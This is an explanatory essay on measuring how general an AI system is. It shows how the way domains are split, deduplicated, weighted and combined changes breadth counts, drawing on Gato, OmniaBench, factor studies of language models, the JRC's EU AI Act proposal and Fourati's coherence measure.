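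If a system must pass at least n domains, a longer list makes the test easier. When the average of several parts reaches the pass mark, at least one part must reach it too, so splitting a domain never reduces the number of passes and may add several. Nicolas Moës proposed a rule of this kind, requiring ten or more tasks from an official EU list. Uuk and colleagues warn that officials would have to keep updating such a list, because new products constantly create new tasks. Each addition could make the rule easier to meet but never harder, unless officials also raised the required number. If they raised it in proportion to the length of the list, the rule would require a fixed share of the tasks, and splitting could make it easier or harder to meet.

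### The duplicate test

Listing a domain twice under two names is the least defensible way to split it. A count passes the duplicate test if doing this never changes the result.

The idea comes from voting theory. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at twelve against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he also nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

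Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the group between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a clone wins or which outsider wins. Plurality voting fails this test because clones take votes from each other.

Under the Borda rule, clones help each other instead. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot. Suppose three voters prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins by 3 points to 2. If a clone of Y then enters and every voter ranks it just below Y, Y wins by 7 points to 6. Duplicating a domain that a system passes inflates a breadth count in a similar way.

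Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues extended the requirement to AI tests in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They wanted a method whose results don't change when redundant copies of a system or task are added, and pointed out that two hundred tasks can look different but test the same skills. A plain average over tasks doesn't meet their requirement.

The three kinds of rule fare differently on the duplicate test:

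- A share fails it. A system that passes three domains out of five has 60%. List one of the three twice and it has 4/6, or 67%, which meets a cut-off of two thirds.
- "At least n domains" fails it too, because a system with nine passes can reach ten through a duplicate.
- "Every domain" satisfies it, because a system that passes a domain also passes an exact copy.

Counting areas instead of tasks only partly solves the problem. In the twelve-task example, suppose the designer duplicates the law task that B fails. B now passes one law task in three, less than half, so its count by areas drops from 75% to 50%.

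In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) reject the requirement that copies of a task make no difference to the result. They object that it would leave an evaluator no way to give an important task more influence. They treat each task as a voter and each AI system as a candidate, so Tideman's clones correspond to near-identical systems, while a duplicated task is more like a person who votes twice.

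This is a good objection to methods that calculate each task's importance from the scores alone, but it is weaker against a breadth count, where the designer can set the weights directly. If law matters twice as much as translation, the designer can give it a weight of 2, which everyone can see and dispute. Listing law twice would have the same effect, but less openly. If two entries turn out to be the same, they can share one weight.

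Partial duplicates, such as Python and Java programming, are harder to handle. Balduzzi and colleagues also wanted small changes in the data to have only small effects. A rule that merges two tasks whenever their correlation exceeds 0.9 doesn't meet this goal, since a change from 0.89 to 0.91 removes a whole domain from the list. Formulas that discount tasks according to how much they overlap can avoid such jumps.

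### Regrouping Gato's 604 tasks

In 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, control robots, caption images and hold a simple conversation. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks and reported that it reached more than half the expert score on over 450 (about 75%) of them. Scores run from 0 for random play to 100 for an expert on that task, usually another AI system.

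Of the 604 tasks, 596 involve controlling something, and the other eight are collections of text or images. Many control tasks share a software environment, and several environments appear in more than one version. Merging these versions leaves 11 families.

| Family | Tasks |
|---|---|
| DM Lab (mazes and other 3D worlds) | 254 |
| DM Control Suite (moving simulated bodies) | 110 |
| Atari games | 79 |
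| BabyAI (following instructions on a grid) | 46 |
| Meta-World (a simulated robot arm) | 45 |
| Modular RL (walking with differently shaped bodies) | 38 |
| Procgen (automatically generated games) | 16 |
| Manipulation Playground | 4 |
| Block stacking, simulated and real | 2 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 1 |
| Playroom | 1 |

DM Lab supplies 42% of the 604 tasks. Gato could be said to pass a family if it reaches half the expert score on at least half of the family's tasks. It reached that score on over 450 tasks, so it failed at most 145 of the 596 control tasks. Most families are small, so it could fail nine of the 11 by failing only 123 tasks. The total is therefore consistent with Gato passing anywhere from two families to all 11. DeepMind also reported that Gato reached half the expert score on 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks and did well on nearly all of BabyAI. That raises the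 minimum to three families, so Gato passed between 27% and 100% of them.

The list is even less suitable for judging a system that handles text and images but can't control anything. If such a system passed all eight collections, it would score 1.3% by task, 8% if those collections formed a twelfth family, and 50% if the list had only two entries, "control" and "text and images". DeepMind presumably divided the control tasks so finely because it had that many environments to train on, which is no reason to think those tasks represent most of what a general system should do.

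### How many domains builders end up with

*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a newer list, which a team at Huawei Cloud built and used to train AI agents. The team started with app store categories for consumer tasks, and with GDPval and standard industry classifications for business tasks. For tasks common to most employees, such as reporting and arranging travel, it used GDPval and workplace templates. The team then used language models and human reviewers to help split broad categories, merge redundant ones and try to make entries at the same level similarly broad. The resulting list has 90 domains at one level and 354 at the next.

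| Group | Share of 3 groups | Domains at level 1 | Domains at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 33% | 22 (24%) | 101 (29%) |
| Business | 33% | 38 (42%) | 186 (53%) |
| Employee | 33% | 30 (33%) | 67 (19%) |

A system that passed everything in the business group and nothing else would score 33% on the coarsest list, 42% on the middle one and 53% on the finest. With a cut-off of one half, it would count as general only on the finest list. A system that passed only the employee tasks would score 33% on the coarsest list and 19% on the finest. The team divided the average business domain into nearly five parts and the average employee domain into just over two, so its efforts to even out the levels only partly succeeded.

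Other test builders have chosen very different numbers of domains. *OmniaBench* (2026), a test for AI agents based on the same Huawei list, includes a comparison with earlier tests, in which VitaBench has 3 domains, GAIA2 has 10, and ACEBench has 8 or 68, depending on the level. Passing ten domains would be impossible on VitaBench, a perfect result on GAIA2, and about 15% on ACEBench's finer list.

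### Coarse lists, fine lists and several levels

The strongest practical argument for a coarse list is that each domain contains more tasks. *OmniaBench* has 1,431 tasks, an average of 16 per domain when divided into 90 domains but only 4 when divided into 354. Suppose a system can do 30% of the tasks in every domain and needs half to pass. A perfectly accurate test would give it no passes, but it would pass by luck in about 7% of domains with 16 tasks each and about 35% of domains with 4 tasks each. Dividing the list more finely therefore raises this system's count, even though it is equally weak in every domain.

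Luck also complicates claims of broad improvement. *AgentOmnia* reports that training improved a model in 76 of the 90 domains. On a harder subset of 644 tasks, or about seven per domain, the model's overall pass rate rose from 9% to 37%. Suppose the true pass rate rose by that same amount in every domain, and luck on each task was independent. A test with seven tasks per domain would still show improvement in only about 76 domains. The model may therefore have improved as much in the other 14 domains as in the rest.

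Coarse lists are also easier to read and contain fewer near-duplicates. But they can hide serious gaps, since a system might pass in "medicine" while failing everything about drug interactions. The result in a coarse domain also depends more on which tasks the tester includes, as it did when "contracts" combined drafting and reviewing. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs more detailed results. The Huawei team, for example, used its categories to decide what further training data to produce. A fine list is worth having if the tester can run enough tasks for each entry.

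Reporting several levels takes little extra work, because the same test results can supply every count. It also shows readers whether the verdict on a system depends on the level chosen. However, a company can quote whichever level suits it, and lawmakers still need a single verdict. They could require a system to reach the cut-off at every level, or at just one. In the twelve-task example, with half the tasks enough to pass an area, neither system would count as general if both levels were required, but both would if either level were enough. If the label brings safety duties, accepting either level is the more cautious choice, though it would also cover more systems that most people would consider narrow.

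### What to fix in advance

A designer should choose the level of division that decides the verdict, the cut-off, and the rule for passing a domain before seeing any results. Otherwise, anyone who knows which tasks a system passes can look for a grouping that gives the answer they want. The designer should also publish which tasks belong to each domain, so that others can repeat the count.

The number of tasks limits the number of domains. Even at only 25 tasks per domain, roughly the number per subject in Humanity's Last Exam, 354 domains would need 8,850 tasks and 90 would need 2,250. OmniaBench's 1,431 tasks would be enough for only 57 domains. A designer with that many tasks could base the verdict on a coarser level and publish the finer results only as a guide to possible weaknesses.

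A designer also needs a procedure for revising the list. New tasks can go into existing domains, so that adding twenty kinds of programming doesn't add twenty domains. If a new domain is unavoidable, the designer should test the same systems on the old and new lists and publish both counts. A rule that requires a fixed number of passes should refer to a particular version of the list, and whoever changes the list should have to reconsider that number at the same time.

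## Correcting for domains that overlap

A designer who fixes a list of domains in advance may still include partial duplicates, such as Python and Java programming. The designer can keep both entries instead of merging them, and estimate how many fully distinct domains would have as much variety as the whole list. This number is called the effective number of domains, and there are two common ways to calculate it.

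### Using similarities between domains

Ecologists have the same problem when they measure the variety of life. Six species of barnacle are less varied than six very different animals, but a plain count gives six for both. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, proposed a family of formulas that take similarity into account. Applied to domains, one of the simplest, which they call order 2, is

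D = 1 / (sum over all pairs of pᵢ × zᵢⱼ × pⱼ)

where p is a domain's share of the list and z is the similarity of two domains, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The sum includes each domain paired with itself and counts every other pair twice, once in each order. It equals the average similarity of two domains drawn at random.

Suppose a list contains European history, US history, world history and chemistry, in equal shares. The history subjects are 0.9 similar to one another and have nothing in common with chemistry. The four self-pairs contribute 4 and the six ordered history pairs contribute 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so

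D = 16 / 9.4 = 1.70

Because history takes up three quarters of the list, D is lower than the slightly more than 2 one might expect for history and chemistry. If the designer cut history's total share to about 52%, D would rise to 2.07, the highest possible value for these similarities. Leinster explains in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) that every table of similarities has exactly one such maximum.

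Leinster and Cobbold also show how reclassifying a species affects D. Three unrelated species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, which gives a D of 2.17. Biologists then decide that the largest species is really two, with 30% each. If they treat the two as unrelated, D rises to 3.57. If they give the two a similarity of 0.9, D rises only to 2.26, and with a similarity of 1 it doesn't change.

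The formula therefore passes the duplicate test only if the two copies split the original's share. Most breadth counts weight every entry equally, so listing a domain twice doubles its weight relative to the others. For example, a list of three unrelated domains has a D of 3. If the designer lists one of them twice and gives all four entries equal shares, D falls to 16/6 ≈ 2.67, making the list look less varied. The maximum D is 3 with or without the copy, so it avoids this problem.

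Someone still has to choose the similarity values. In one example, Leinster and Cobbold used 0.5 for butterflies of the same genus and admitted that the number was arbitrary. When they treated all species as unrelated, the butterflies in the forest canopy looked at least as diverse as those below it, but with the 0.5, those below looked more diverse on most of their measures. They argue that diversity is subjective anyway, since it depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. Ignoring similarity is also a choice, because it sets the similarity between any two different species to zero.

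### Using correlations between scores

The participation ratio requires no judgements of similarity, only scores from many systems on the same tests. It relies on principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between systems as possible. It then finds a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, λ, which is the amount of variation it captures, with each test contributing 1 to the total. The participation ratio is

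PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

For ten uncorrelated tests, every eigenvalue is 1 and the ratio is 10. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 and the other nine are 0.2, so

PR = 10² / (8.2² + 9 × 0.2²) = 100 / 67.6 = 1.48

Ten subjects correlated this strongly count as about one and a half.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared correlations. The participation ratio is therefore the same as Leinster and Cobbold's D with equal shares and the squared correlation as the similarity. Duplicates cause the same problem here, lowering the ratio from 3 to 2.67 in the earlier example.

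Squaring creates another problem, because a correlation of −1 then counts as perfect similarity. Chess and Go had that correlation in the earlier sample of specialist programs, so their participation ratio would be 1 and they would count as a single domain, even though no program in the sample can play both. A designer who uses the similarity formula can set negative correlations to zero.

### What factor studies of language models find

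Several studies have looked for a few factors that explain language models' scores across many tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on roughly 30 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next piece of text. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and instead found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reported that three components explained about 97% of the variance. The first was close to an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

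Most later studies also find one large dimension, though its size varies a lot. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores published by Artificial Analysis, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores from technical reports and other published evaluations. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creative work, and *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks from psychology. The table also includes *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 study by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren for the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

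| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | 33 | 4 benchmarks | 69% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | A set of psychological tasks | 39% |

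For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for tests of human abilities. The JRC study's components explain 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance, so its four benchmarks count as about 1.9 domains by the participation ratio. Krakauer's five benchmarks count as only 1.23.

These percentages partly reflect how researchers chose and scored the tests. In *AGC-Bench*, the main factor explained 73.6% of the variance on datasets scored by formula and 85.5% on datasets scored by another language model. The models may have looked more consistent in the second group because the same kind of judge scored all their work, though the datasets also differed. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

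Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because one dimension predicts most results well. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the underlying data explains about half the variance. The second is borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and completing long tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation between benchmarks of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

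### Whether one factor makes breadth one thing

Even if a single factor explains most of the variance, it doesn't follow that breadth is one thing or that a good mathematics test could stand in for the whole list. One reason is that correlations depend on which systems are sampled, as they did for chess and Go.

Suppose a model's score in each subject has two parts: one that depends on the model's size and is the same in every subject, and one that is specific to the subject and independent of everything else. If V is the variance of the first part and U is the variance of the second, the correlation between any two subjects is

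r = V / (V + U)

In a sample of models that range from very small to very large, V might be 4 and U might be 1. The correlation is then 0.8, and ten subjects count as 1.5. If an evaluator compares only models of similar size, V might fall to 0.25 while U stays at 1. The correlation then drops to 0.2, and the same ten subjects count as 7.4.

Model size seems to explain much of the general factor in real models. In *CogBattery*, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors found by earlier studies are often just proxies for size. In his statistical model, which includes size as a separate influence on abilities, the dominant factor disappears.

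Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the effective number of dimensions rose from 1.23 to 1.61. One dimension still dominated, so progress over time can't be the whole explanation. Krakauer also found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 to early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, which is too few to show a trend.

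The samples in these studies also consist almost entirely of general-purpose language models. A breadth count has to cover specialists too, such as AlphaZero or a model trained only on code. Even if law and programming scores have a correlation of 0.9 among chatbots, a code-only model may know no law. Adding a few such models to a large sample would hardly change the correlation, even though they are the systems the count is meant to identify.

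#### Gaps in a single model

Even among chatbots, when scores in two subjects are highly correlated, a model can pass one and fail the other. Suppose every pair of ten subjects has a correlation of 0.8, scores follow a bell curve, and the pass mark in each subject is the median score. Of the models that pass a given subject, about one in five will fail any other given subject, and 54% will fail at least one of the other nine. Even so, the participation ratio counts the ten subjects as only 1.5 domains.

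*DEPART* (2026), a study of how models perform in different languages, shows the same thing in real scores. On language understanding, the identity of the model explained 66.7% of the variance in scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. On reasoning, models' overall averages typically differed by about 6 percentage points, but a model's score on a particular benchmark was typically about 12 points above or below what its average and the benchmark's difficulty would predict. *DEPART* concludes that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

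#### Many small skills

A single factor can also appear when there is no general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests correlate because each draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also draw on.

Suppose there are 100 independent skills, all equally important. Each of ten tests uses a random 80 of them, and a system's score is the sum of its levels in those 80. Two tests will share about 64 skills, so their correlation will be about

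r = 64 / 80 = 0.8

A factor study would find one dimension that explains 82% of the variance, and the participation ratio would be about 1.5, even though a system can be good or bad at 100 separate things and nothing makes it good at all of them.

Epoch AI makes a related distinction between a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves everything, and a "contingent" world, in which developers improve each ability separately because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated test follow the general dimension, though outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model because they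 can't see its training data.

Krakauer looked for separate abilities by removing the first component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation underneath the general factor. However, the first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to sum to nearly zero. This alone produces an average correlation of around −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), though the sample had only 19 models.

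### A proposal to use the first component in EU law

The JRC study would use the first component to decide which models have "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and having them is one ground for classifying a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed the method as outside experts, and it isn't the Commission's position. It works as follows:

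1. The regulator collects scores for many models on a diverse set of benchmarks and adjusts each benchmark to a common scale.
2. It calculates the first principal component, which supplies a weight for each benchmark.
3. It picks a reference model on the borderline and uses that model's weighted score as the threshold.
4. Developers test new models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for example, needs no further tests.

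Their worked example has four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The paper sets its threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It calls this choice arbitrary and says a stronger model would have been more realistic by July 2025. It proposes updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

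Dropping any one of the four benchmarks changed the order of only about 4% of the pairs of models. Hobbhahn and colleagues count this as a strength, and for ranking models it is. But it also means that the score is insensitive to a gap in any one area. A model that got 80% on the other three benchmarks and zero on HumanEval would score

0.8 × (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30) − 5.25 = 1.29

and easily pass the threshold without being able to program. This may be acceptable in a test of how advanced a model is, but it would be a serious fault in a test of breadth.

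The data also need more work, as Hobbhahn and colleagues say. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 1.5% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among the four options should give about 25%, so its run probably failed too. With only 33 models, a few such failures could noticeably change the components and therefore the weights.

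### When to correct for overlap

A correction is most useful when one part of a list contains many near-duplicates. In the example with three history subjects and chemistry, a system that passes only history gets 75% on a plain count, and one that passes only chemistry gets 25%. The designer could weight the subjects by the shares that maximize D, which are about 17% for each history subject and 48% for chemistry. The two systems would then get 52% and 48%. Adding a fourth kind of history would barely change these weighted scores.

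The effective number of domains is a poor choice for the score itself. Suppose an evaluator divides the effective number of domains a system passes by the effective number for the whole list. With ten subjects, each pair correlated at 0.8, a system that passes only one would get 1/1.48 = 68%, and a system that passes nine would get 99%. Weights based on the maximum D would give the two systems 10% and 90%, because the ten subjects overlap equally and would therefore have equal weights.

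Weights based on overlap can also hide a system's failure in a whole domain. Suppose physics is 0.9 similar to mathematics and 0.9 similar to engineering, while mathematics and engineering are 0.7 similar to each other. The weights that maximize D are then half for mathematics, half for engineering and zero for physics, so a system that failed physics completely could still score 100%. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum weight for every domain, or by correcting only for entries that are almost the same.

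If the similarities between domains come from correlations across AI systems, a system's breadth count can change because another company released a new model, even though the system stayed the same. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the sample of systems for a set period, or by judging similarity from what the tasks involve or what people could do with them. If two subjects have a correlation of 0.9 among chatbots but lead to very different kinds of harm, the regulator has good reason to treat them as unrelated.

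Correlations can still save money on testing. If law and history scores nearly always rise together in similar models, an evaluator might test history first and run the more expensive law test only on models that do well. But for the final count, the evaluator should test law directly, because a prediction based on other models' scores can't show whether a particular model is an exception.

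## Setting weights and combining the scores

Correcting for overlap prevents double counting, but it gives no reason to weight law more heavily than chess. A designer who thinks some domains matter more needs another basis for the weights, and also a rule for combining the weighted scores.

### Where weights come from

Equal weights are the most common choice, and the AGI score uses them to reward breadth. But the weight each subject gets then depends on how the list is divided. On a list of nine domains, each has a weight of 11%. If the designer splits one of them in two, each of the ten domains has 10%, so the two halves together have twice the weight of any other domain. In the AGI score, merging memory storage and retrieval into one domain would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 61%, because its zero for storage would count for less.

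Weighting domains by their number of test questions makes every question count the same, so a few odd questions can't change the total much. But the weights then reflect how easy questions were to find, as with professional law in MMLU.

Economic weights, such as each domain's share of total wages, suit someone who wants to know how much paid work a system could do, but they can make a narrow system look general. If a list contained only software and translation, and programmers earned 99 times as much in total as translators, a code-only model would score 99%. Economic weights also change with prices. Once AI makes translation cheap, translators' share of wages falls, so translation loses weight just as systems become good at it. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value from their definition, arguing that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft have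 reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that needs no list drawn up by people. Their "universal intelligence" covers every task that a computer program can describe, and gives simpler tasks more weight:

U = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is the system's expected reward on the task, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit task counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. This weighting keeps the total finite even though there are infinitely many tasks, and it favours systems that try simple explanations first.

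No program can calculate K for every task, so evaluators can only approximate the measure. A deeper objection is that K depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which the programs are written. Chess takes a long program in most languages but a very short one in a language with a built-in command for chess. There is a limit to how much K can differ between any two reference machines, but a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any computable way of behaving scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. A designer who weights tasks by simplicity therefore still has to choose the weights, by choosing the reference machine. Weighting by simplicity also gives almost no weight to anything as complicated as nursing.

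### Expert judgement and the case for equal weights

Experts can also set weights directly. Reynolds argues that they should for the AGI score, because some abilities support the others. With equal weights, a zero for speed lowers the score as much as a zero for memory storage, even though a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, while a system that retains nothing can't build on experience.

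Ideally, Reynolds would weaken one ability at a time and measure how much the others suffer. Nobody can ethically do this to people, and outsiders can't easily do it to a commercial model, so he proposes a provisional formula:

weight = λg + (1 − λ)s

Here g is based on how strongly an ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and s is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it. Both are scaled to add up to 1 across the ten domains. He would vary λ from 0.6 to 0.9, so that the human data always count for more than the judgement. He also offers an illustrative set of weights:

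| Domain | Reynolds's weight | GPT-5's score in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 70% |
| General knowledge | 13% | 90% |
| Mathematics | 13% | 100% |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 100% |
| Working memory | 12% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 8% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 60% |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | 40% |
| Speed | 6% | 30% |

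With Reynolds's weights, GPT-5 scores 64% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 scores 30% instead of 27%. The weights also affect a breadth count. If the pass mark is 50% in each domain, GPT-5 passes five of the ten domains, and those five make up 50% of the total with equal weights and 60% with Reynolds's.

GPT-5 scores higher with Reynolds's weights, which is odd because his main complaint is that equal weights are too lenient on a system that can't store memories. He gives storage only 7%, so a zero there lowers the total less than it would under equal weights. He presents the numbers as a starting point, and another expert could reasonably give storage 20%. But then the weights would depend mostly on that expert's judgement and not on the human data.

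There are good reasons to keep the weights equal. Correlations found in people may not hold for language models. Unequal weights also give companies more to lobby about, since a developer whose model can't hear would benefit from a low weight for hearing. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about definitions of AGI, arguing that one written by a party that profits from the verdict isn't necessarily wrong but is less suitable as a public standard. Elaborate weights also may not improve predictions. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up standardised scores often predicts outcomes about as well as using weights fitted to past data, and sometimes better when there are few past cases.

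Reynolds replies that equal weighting is "a strong claim that all abilities matter equally". He's right, but a regulator can still use equal weighting as a default if the list was divided with that in mind. He recommends that laboratories publish both scores. A gap of more than ten points would be a warning that the system's abilities are uneven, and a gap of less than five would mean that equal weights did little harm. GPT-5's gap is seven points, which falls between these two thresholds.

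### Stated weights and actual influence

Two domains can have the same weight and very different effects on the result. Suppose an index gives mathematics and law half the weight each. Among the systems compared, mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and law scores one of 5 points, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the total is

0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 5² = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25

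so mathematics accounts for 94% of the differences between systems. To give the subjects equal influence, the designer would have to give law 80% of the weight.

Correlations have a similar effect. Suppose an index gives physics, chemistry and history a third of the weight each, and the scores in each subject are equally spread out. Physics and chemistry have a correlation of 0.8, and neither is correlated with history. In 2013 Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli proposed measuring a component's importance by how much of the variance in the total would disappear, on average, if that component were fixed. In this simple case, that is the square of the component's correlation with the total, which is 70% for physics, 70% for chemistry and 22% for history. The figures add up to more than 100% because physics and chemistry share much of their influence. History has the same weight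 as physics but is less than a third as important by this measure.

Domains can still vary unequally after scores are converted into passes. If a share q of systems passes a domain, the variance of the result is q(1 − q), which is about five times as large when half the systems pass as when 95% do. A domain that every system passes has no effect on their ranking, but it moves every system closer to an absolute cut-off by its full stated weight. Unequal variation is therefore less of a concern when classifying systems by a cut-off than when ranking them.

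Changing the tests in an index can matter as much as changing their weights, as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index shows. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, averages ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. It dropped three tests on which the best models had become hard to tell apart (MMLU-Pro, a mathematics competition and a programming test). It added a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, a set of research-level physics problems, and GDPval-AA. The top score fell from 73 to 50, although the models hadn't become worse.

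Dropping a test sets its weight to zero. Dropping tests on which the leading models scored nearly the same made little difference to their ranking, but it removed points that almost all of them had been getting. A cut-off of 60 would have classed the best model as general under the old version and narrow under the new one. The company has since revised the index again.

Grouping tests into categories protects the index against one kind of splitting. If the company adds a third coding test, coding still has 25% of the weight. But converting a test to a common scale can change its influence even if its weight stays the same. GDPval-AA produces Elo ratings, which have no natural zero or maximum. If the scale from 0 to 100 covers 2,000 rating points, a lead of 200 is worth 10 points on the test. If it covers 1,000, the same lead is worth 20.

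### How far strengths can make up for weaknesses

Reynolds's complaint about memory is hard to answer with weights alone. In a weighted average, a zero in one domain lowers the total score by at most that domain's weight. To make a zero lower the score further, the designer has to limit compensation, the extent to which a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another.

Power means offer a range of such limits. For scores s and weights w that add up to 1,

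M = (w₁s₁^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, s₁^w₁ × … × sₙ^wₙ. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The table compares two systems with the same arithmetic mean in two equally weighted domains.

| Rule | p | Scores of 60 and 60 | Scores of 100 and 20 |
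|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 60 | 33 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 60 | 20 |

A lower p also makes improvements in the weaker domain count for more. For the uneven system, an extra point in either domain raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount. A small improvement in the weak domain raises the geometric mean five times as much as the same improvement in the strong one, and raises the harmonic mean 25 times as much.

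A breadth count limits compensation differently. Points above the pass mark add nothing to the count, so a perfect score in mathematics offsets a failing score of 40 in law no more than a bare pass would. But a pass in mathematics can still offset a fail in law, and a score just below the pass mark counts the same as zero. Requiring a pass in every domain is the same as requiring the lowest score to reach the pass mark.

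Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean hides serious gaps. People's abilities depend on one another, he points out, and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Instead of choosing one value of p, he averages the result over all values from −1 to 1. He applied this to the AGI score's ten domains:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
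|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

His starting figure for GPT-5 is 58%, while the original paper gives 57%, which is also the mean of GPT-5's ten domain scores. This difference hardly affects the results. GPT-5's total falls by more than half, but it goes from about twice GPT-4's score to more than three times.

The 24% figure depends heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each one with a millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%, and its average over the range about 36%. Such small values usually can't be distinguished by testing, since a system that can answer 1% of questions has a 37% chance of failing a hundred in a row.

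Storage alone causes most of the drop. Fourati also imagines a future model that matches GPT-5 in every domain except storage, where it scores 30%. On the original domain scores, that would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points but the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. Anyone who finds equal weights arbitrary should also be uncomfortable with the geometric mean, because it gives one domain far more influence here than the other nine.

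Splitting a domain into parts also lowers scores more when strong parts can compensate less for weak ones. When Fourati used geometric means within the domains as well, GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% to nearly zero because it had failed some of the parts. Its reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all the parts count equally. If the list of parts were detailed enough, almost any system would score zero on at least one.

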